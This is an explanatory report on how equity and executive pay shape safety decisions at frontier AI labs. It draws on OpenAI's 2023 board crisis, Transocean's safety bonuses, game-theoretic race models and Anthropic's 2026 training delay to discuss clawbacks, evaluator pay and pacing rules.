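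Fried and Reiter found only three companies with overseers of this kind, the others being OpenAI and Anthropic, so their evidence is thin. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an overseer who hurts investors while advancing the mission may be doing the job as intended. In the early-release case, a director who blocked the release at a 5% chance of disaster would cost shareholders money on average but spare outsiders a much larger loss.

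### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time: Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley of the research organization RAND, and former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo. The board controlled the commercial company and had no duty to earn money for its investors. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the commercial company, learned of the decision minutes beforehand.

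Early press reports linked the decision to fears that Altman was releasing products too fast. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner, testifying in Musk's lawsuit, gave Altman's lack of candor and resistance to oversight as the reasons. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified about growing doubts that the board was meaningfully overseeing the commercial company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The directors therefore seem to have acted because they doubted they could supervise Altman in general, not because of one dangerous model.

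Microsoft and other investors pressed for Sam Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive.

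By Monday, 700 of the 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They told the directors, "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). On Wednesday the board announced that Altman would return and that every remaining director except D'Angelo would step down.

OpenAI's staff had an unusual amount of money at stake the week Altman was fired. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that employees had been about to sell shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation in the previous sale, and the deal might have closed within weeks. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the deal was back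 on after his return, for up to $1 billion of stock or possibly more. If employees sold the full $1 billion, they would receive an average of about $1.3 million each. Gulf News later reported that OpenAI had completed the sale at the $86 billion valuation.

### What the episode says about equity

The episode strongly supports one part of the amoral drift argument. Directors with full legal control and little or no money at stake could not carry out their decision, because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere.

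It is much weaker evidence about why the staff signed. Employees who thought the company was collapsing had reason to sign even if they owned no stock, because they could lose their jobs, colleagues and research. The directors had explained very little. McCauley testified that she and others heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to describe an "evil coup". Microsoft's technology chief had also publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who moved there, which made the threat to leave more believable and reduced what employees would lose by leaving.

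To separate these motives, researchers would have to compare employees who held a lot of stock with those who held little. No public record lists what each person owned, and since 91% of the staff signed, there are few non-signers to compare with the rest.

Equity did not determine everyone's behavior. Sutskever, who still owned a stake when he left in 2024, had considered removing Altman for at least a year, then changed sides within days. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Todor Markov, a former employee who supported Musk's lawsuit, told Fortune that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. A judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

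Fried and Reiter believe the directors damaged their own cause. Altman stayed, while some of the most safety-minded leaders, including Sutskever and the technology chief Mira Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. The danger to investors is clear, but any claim about the effect on safety is a guess. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing.

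The directors might have done better with a narrower decision, such as delaying one model for three months, which gives staff less reason to walk out than dismissing a popular chief executive does. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board could have discovered this mistake by talking to a few senior people first.

OpenAI's overseers can now intervene in narrower decisions. As a condition of the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation be able to halt a release, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't also sit on the commercial company's board. On safety and security, that company's directors must consider only the mission, not profit. But the staff's stock is worth far more than in 2023, so a committee that halted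 a release could face even stronger resistance. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will hold back progress soon, partly because key engineers could take a blocked project to a rival.

They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can change or end the Trust. They expect this "kill switch" to stop trustees from acting unreasonably, and think investors would hesitate to use it when humanity was in danger. But investors and trustees may disagree about whether the danger is real, and the switch lets investors, who profit from a release, formally overrule the trustees.

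### Transocean's safety bonus

A board can also leave the chief executive in charge and reward safety directly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests share awards that grow if a lab meets its safety goals over about three years and shrink if accidents happen. Companies in dangerous industries already pay safety bonuses, and one paid them after a famous disaster.

Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Oil flowed into the sea for months. According to *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011), the company told shareholders a year later that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance" by certain statistical measures.

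According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, safety made up 25% of the executives' annual bonus and was judged on two equally weighted measures. One was the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted the same as a sprain that kept someone from their normal duties. The rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which earned 95.2% of the target payout.

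The other measure scored how bad each incident could have been, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Incidents across the fleet scored 7,133 points that year. Nine deaths would add 270 points, less than 4% of the total. The company beat its target and earned 134.8%. Neither measure counted spilled oil.

Together the two measures would have paid 115% of the target for safety in the year of the explosion. Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee cut the payout for the injury rate to zero but did not change the payout for the other measure.

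| Part of the 2010 bonus | Weight | Payout, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 25% | 67.4%, cut from 115% |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% |
| Installing new business software | 15% | About 186% |
| Total | 100% | 44.8% |

The executives therefore earned more for installing software than for safety. The committee's cut cost the chief executive, Steven Newman, roughly $107,000 in a year when his target for long-term stock awards was $5.4 million.

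The committee had canceled the safety part of the bonus in 2008 because of deaths, and the whole bonus in 2009 after deaths in four regions within a short time. In correspondence published by Transocean (2011), the SEC asked the company to explain why it had then paid for safety in 2010, and to give a fuller basis for its "best year" claim. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses, totaling $250,000, to the victims' families, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011).

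### Why counting accidents fails

Injury rates measure common accidents, such as falls and dropped tools, which have different causes from explosions. In 2007, the panel that investigated BP's Texas City refinery warned that BP was relying on injury rates to judge its risk of a major accident.

A bonus for avoiding disasters does little to reward care, because disasters are rare even under careless leaders. Suppose a careless leader has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careful one 0.1%. If a lab pays a $10 million bonus for each year without a disaster, the careless leader collects it 99% of the time and the careful one 99.9%. Being careful is worth only $90,000 a year on average, so a leader who can gain more than that by cutting tests has a financial incentive to cut them.

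A lab could count near misses, which are more common than accidents, but leaders can lower the count by not looking for them. At Transocean, the managers responsible for a rig scored the severity of its incidents, although the company reviewed their reports.

### Safety pay at California's utilities and Microsoft

In 2019, after power lines had started deadly wildfires, California passed a law linking utility executives' pay to safety. Under *Public Utilities Code section 8389* (Public.Law), an electric utility that wants a safety certificate needs a board committee with safety expertise and a regulator's approval of how it pays its executives. Guidance from the state's Wildfire Safety Division (2020) explained how utilities should apply for approval of their 2021 plans. The law suggests that a utility could tie all incentive pay to safety and withhold all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic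 wildfire that kills someone.

The state's utilities commission presumes that a company with the certificate acted reasonably (Energy Safety, 2023). That presumption can help a utility pass the cost of a fire on to its customers. Energy Safety, the office that now approves the plans, has approved those of PG&E and three other utilities, but it does not set salaries.

An approved plan can still have targets that are easy to meet. The state's Public Advocates Office (2021), which represents customers, complained that PG&E had not set concrete milestones for all its measures. It also wanted utilities to publish past results and explain how they had chosen their targets. Without past results, outsiders can't tell a demanding target from one the company already meets. A state that offered AI labs a similar legal benefit would first need to check that the targets were demanding, or it could reduce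 a lab's liability in exchange for a bonus plan that changed nothing.

Microsoft linked execut

ive pay to security in 2024, after a government review board investigated how Chinese hackers got into American officials' email and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine one third of the part of senior executives' bonuses that depended on individual performance. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, but his total pay rose to $79 million. In 2025 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier fix had not fully closed. This failure does not prove that the pay link was useless, since nobody knows how many others it prevented.

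Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) are skeptical of such links in general. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, they examined how S&P 100 companies tied chief executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Most of the goals covered only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups. An executive paid to improve those aspects may neglect others that matter more. In almost every case, outsiders could not tell whether the goals gave executives a real incentive or just raised their pay.

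Both criticisms apply to AI labs. A leader with a bonus for preventing cyberattacks might take staff away from testing whether models deceive their users. And a lab that kept its safety targets secret could pay the bonus every year without anyone outside knowing whether the leader had earned it.

### What a lab could score instead

A better bonus would reward actions that a board can observe every year. It could depend on whether the lab finished its planned tests before each release, how quickly it disclosed serious problems, and whether outside testers confirmed the fixes. Leaders could still game these measures by planning easy tests or splitting one problem into several. The board should have outsiders choose the tests and decide which problems count as serious.

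Outsiders could also hide known flaws in test versions of a model and see how many the lab's staff catch. If they hide 20, a careful team might find about 18 and a careless one about 10. This would give the board useful evidence within a year, without waiting for a disaster. Some test versions should have no hidden flaws, so that staff can't score well by raising an alarm every time.

A bonus like this could work for hired managers. The manager in the severance example, with a safe job and no severance, would release early at any chance of disaster below 5.9%. A further $3.9 million, paid only if she finished the tests, would lower her break-even probability to 1.3%, the same as for the company and outsiders combined. The leader with $20 billion of stock would need a bonus of about $1.7 billion.

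*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns that a board could adjust the scores if it has drifted from its mission, and favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. An award that pays out after three years would also miss harms that emerge slowly.

### Paying evaluators in cash

Any safety score depends on the people who run the tests and judge the results, and labs typically pay those people partly in stock. An Anthropic employee with the average holding of about $44 million would give up $4.4 million by blocking a release that would have raised the share price by 10%. Some people who work on AI safety therefore want labs to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash.

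The main objection to paying risk evaluators separately is that a warning is more convincing when it costs the person who gives it a lot of money. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator who has the same financial stake in the lab as they do, and dismiss one on a separate pay scheme as an outsider, much as OpenAI's staff turned on the board in 2023. But that cost also makes the evaluator less likely to give the warning at all. A lab with clear rules should also act on the test results, whatever the evaluator stands to lose.

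Expense used to be a stronger objection, because young companies have little cash and so pay in stock. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers special bonds as another way to raise cash. The company would not have to repay one type if it met its social goals. Another type would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting existing shareholders' stakes. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy these bonds. But a large lab doesn't need them to pay a small group. If Anthropic gave 100 evaluators an extra $1 million a year each, it would spend $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $131 billion it had before its listing.

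Paying evaluators in cash would not change how much stock they already own, so a lab would also have to ask them to sell it or choose evaluators who hold little. The same rules would have to cover the managers who can overrule the evaluators, or those managers would have the same conflict of interest. Evaluators could still lose their jobs for an unwelcome result. Fixing their pay for several years and allowing only an independent committee to dismiss them would help.

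Evaluators from outside the lab avoid some of these problems. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that staff from the nonprofit METR would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. METR relies on donations and says it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is a startup partly owned by outside investors, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in 2025.

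Donations can also create a conflict of interest. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away most of their stock, some of the money could go to nonprofits that work on AI safety. An evaluator that depended on these gifts would have a larger budget when Anthropic's share price rose, even if none of its staff owned shares.

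## Catastrophes and motives that pay cannot reach

Escrow accounts, clawbacks and safety bonuses all work by changing how rich a leader ends up. They do nothing if the disaster kills the leader, and little if a rival would build the same system anyway or if the leader cares more about something other than money.

### When the leader would die too

In the early-release case, the leader survived the disaster and minded being poorer. If the disaster instead kills everyone, nobody remains to collect a penalty, so raising it by $10 billion changes nothing. The same is true if people survive but courts and banks do not.

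The leader still has their own life to lose. How much that deters them depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works this out for society as a whole, asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's annual spending.

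In his first model, AI makes spending grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction would have reached one in three. Society should stop much sooner if extra wealth loses its value faster. Economists measure this with a number called gamma, which is 1 for log utility. With a gamma of 2, each doubling of someone's spending halves the gap between their wellbeing and the most that money can provide. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction is 4%.

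The same formulas work for one rich person. Suppose the leader spends $40 million a year, a thousand times the average, and a successful early release would let them spend 10% more. With log utility, they would accept up to a 0.73% chance of a disaster that killed them. With a gamma of 2, they would accept at most a one in 77,000 chance, because more money could hardly improve their life.

For comparison, suppose the release is worth $150 billion to shareholders, and each of 8 billion deaths counts as a loss of $1 million, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for Americans. For society as a whole, the release then breaks even if the chance of killing everyone is about one in 53,000. The leader with a gamma of 2 accepts slightly less risk than that, while the leader with log utility accepts nearly 400 times as much. No penalty after the disaster can close that gap, but a little concern for strangers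 could. If the leader with log utility valued each stranger's life at a millionth of their own, they would refuse any risk above about one in a million.

Money alone therefore cannot easily explain why leaders keep building AI if they put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% or more and expect to die in it. Some may hope that AI will lengthen lives, including their own. In Jones' second model, AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. With a gamma of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth, but up to 29% if AI also halved the death rate. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra spending does. On his assumptions, a leader too rich to gain anything from more money would accept a 25% chance of immediate death to halve their own death rate.

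No pay plan can change that motive. But the 25% figure comes from comparing having such medicine with never having it, and a leader who skips three months of safety tests gets it only three months sooner. On the same assumptions, that is worth a risk of about one in 800. A leader who would accept a much higher risk must think that waiting would do more than delay the medicine, perhaps because a rival would get there first.

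### When a rival would build it anyway

Suppose two labs each have a leader with $20 billion of stock. If one releases early and the other waits, $2 billion moves from the slower leader's stake to the faster one's. If both release early, neither gains. Each early release carries a separate 5% chance of a disaster that would wipe out both stakes. The table shows the average value of one leader's stake in each case.

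| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Leader waits | $20.0 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Leader releases early | $20.9 billion | $18.1 billion |

Releasing early is better for the leader whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early and end up with $18.1 billion instead of $20 billion, and a 9.75% chance of disaster. If they could make a binding agreement to wait, they would accept no risk, because the race only moves money between them.

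The pressure is stronger if both models share a flaw, so that releasing either would cause the same disaster. Once the rival has released its model, a leader who waits loses a tenth of their stake and prevents nothing. The leader therefore gains by releasing unless the disaster is certain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that gets there sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a racing lab will accept it:

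N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the labs' total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule for all three labs, it is 0.25%.

In Gan's main example, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, only 27% of the improvement from the common rule.

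Pay could affect the chance of catastrophe through the prize for beating rivals. When Gan halves the prize's share of the labs' value and keeps κ the same, research falls to about 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Pay reform might have a similar effect if every lab made its leader's pay depend less on beating rivals, and if leaders rather than shareholders set the pace. Rewarding safety spending would reduce the risk less. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

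These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65%, averaged over two ways of calculating that share.

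The labs in Gan's model also choose a speed once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without any law because each fears losing its future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

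In this model, firms that care more about distant profits are more likely to hold back. This is another argument for making leaders keep their stock for a long time.

Slowing down also frees computing power for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a single regulated lab should take that power from customers or from capability research. Taking a moderate amount from customers, most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case. If capability research uses more than about 64% of the lab's computing power, the lab gives up less by taking the power from there. A leader with a sales bonus would have a reason to resist taking computing power from customers, and one with an award for beating rivals would have a reason to resist taking it from capability research.

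### Mission, control and standing

Amodei writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for disease and came to AI because he thought it would speed up that work. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that careful practices can succeed and rivals copy them. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

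Someone who believes this has a reason to stay ahead even if they own no shares. The leader of a top lab also has a say in how AI develops and a standing among researchers that money does not buy. These motives can encourage the same behavior as stock, so outsiders who see a lab hurry cannot tell which motive is causing it.

Sam Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, yet the company has stayed in the race to build frontier AI. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns* that in September 2026 he postponed its stock market listing beyond that year, saying that safety and alignment came first. A chief executive with billions of dollars in unlisted stock might have found that harder. His case suggests that a leader without stock can still keep a company in the race, but can also give up a financial opportunity.

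Altman's case does not show how much stock would have changed his decisions, because he may still expect a grant and faces pressure from staff and investors who own stock. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's confidential filing for a listing set up closer scrutiny of possible conflicts with his large personal investments.

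### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's founders own a lot of stock, and they have slowed down a little. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that it paused the general release of new frontier models.

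Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had previously delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

Critics think the new measures are too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects more from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next, which could delay the main milestones by about two to four weeks if the company kept it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days.

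*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race too. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead and raised $81 billion, 11 days before Anthropic announced the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

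*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and his critics could both be right. A lab that pauses for six weeks may lose much of its lead without delaying the danger by much, because its rivals keep working.

The delay may not have cost the founders any money. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That added more than $1.7 billion to the value of each founder's holding. Investors may have liked the caution or the prospect of laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals, or they may have been reacting to something else.

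The founders' stock could have influenced them for or against the delay. They cannot sell more until May, which gave them a reason to protect the company's longer-term value, but falling behind could have cost them billions. Their stated concern for safety would explain the delay by itself. To separate these motives, researchers would need to see the same founders make the same decision under a different pay plan.

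### Where pay still counts

Leaders would survive many possible disasters with their money intact. If a swarm of AI agents caused several hundred billion dollars of damage, courts and banks would probably still work, so a clawback could still hurt them.

Pay also affects the hundreds of employees who run tests, report problems and decide whether to support a leader who slows down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Many of them presumably own stock, so people can hold equity and still worry. But the statement also describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and equity probably adds to that pressure.

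Pay also affects who wants to lead a lab. Suppose a contract makes the leader forfeit $1 billion after a disaster. A candidate who puts the chance of disaster at 1% expects to lose $10 million, while one who puts it at 10% expects to lose $100 million. The contract is therefore less attractive to the more worried candidate. A penalty for skipping safety tests avoids this problem, because someone who intends to run the tests expects to lose nothing.

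Such a penalty also works when the possible disaster would kill everyone, because the leader pays it when the release succeeds. In the race between two labs, a leader who had to forfeit $1.1 billion for an early release would do better to wait, whatever the rival did. If both models shared the same flaw, the forfeit would have to be just over $2 billion. The rival's release would still be dangerous, so the same rule has to cover both labs.

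AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that regulators must judge existential risk in advance because a single failure would be irreversible. It proposes that outside assessors with access to each lab estimate its risk, and that the government cap that risk, perhaps at about 1% a month. A leader could forfeit stock if the lab exceeds the cap or has a near miss, and a near miss could also lead to punitive damages. Karpf argues that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties, and the same would be true of these assessors.

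Forfeiting money may still not deter a leader who mainly wants to be first, but losing time might. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. If regulators did the same to any lab that skipped its safety tests, and stopped it from training new models in the meantime, even a leader without stock would have a reason to finish the tests.
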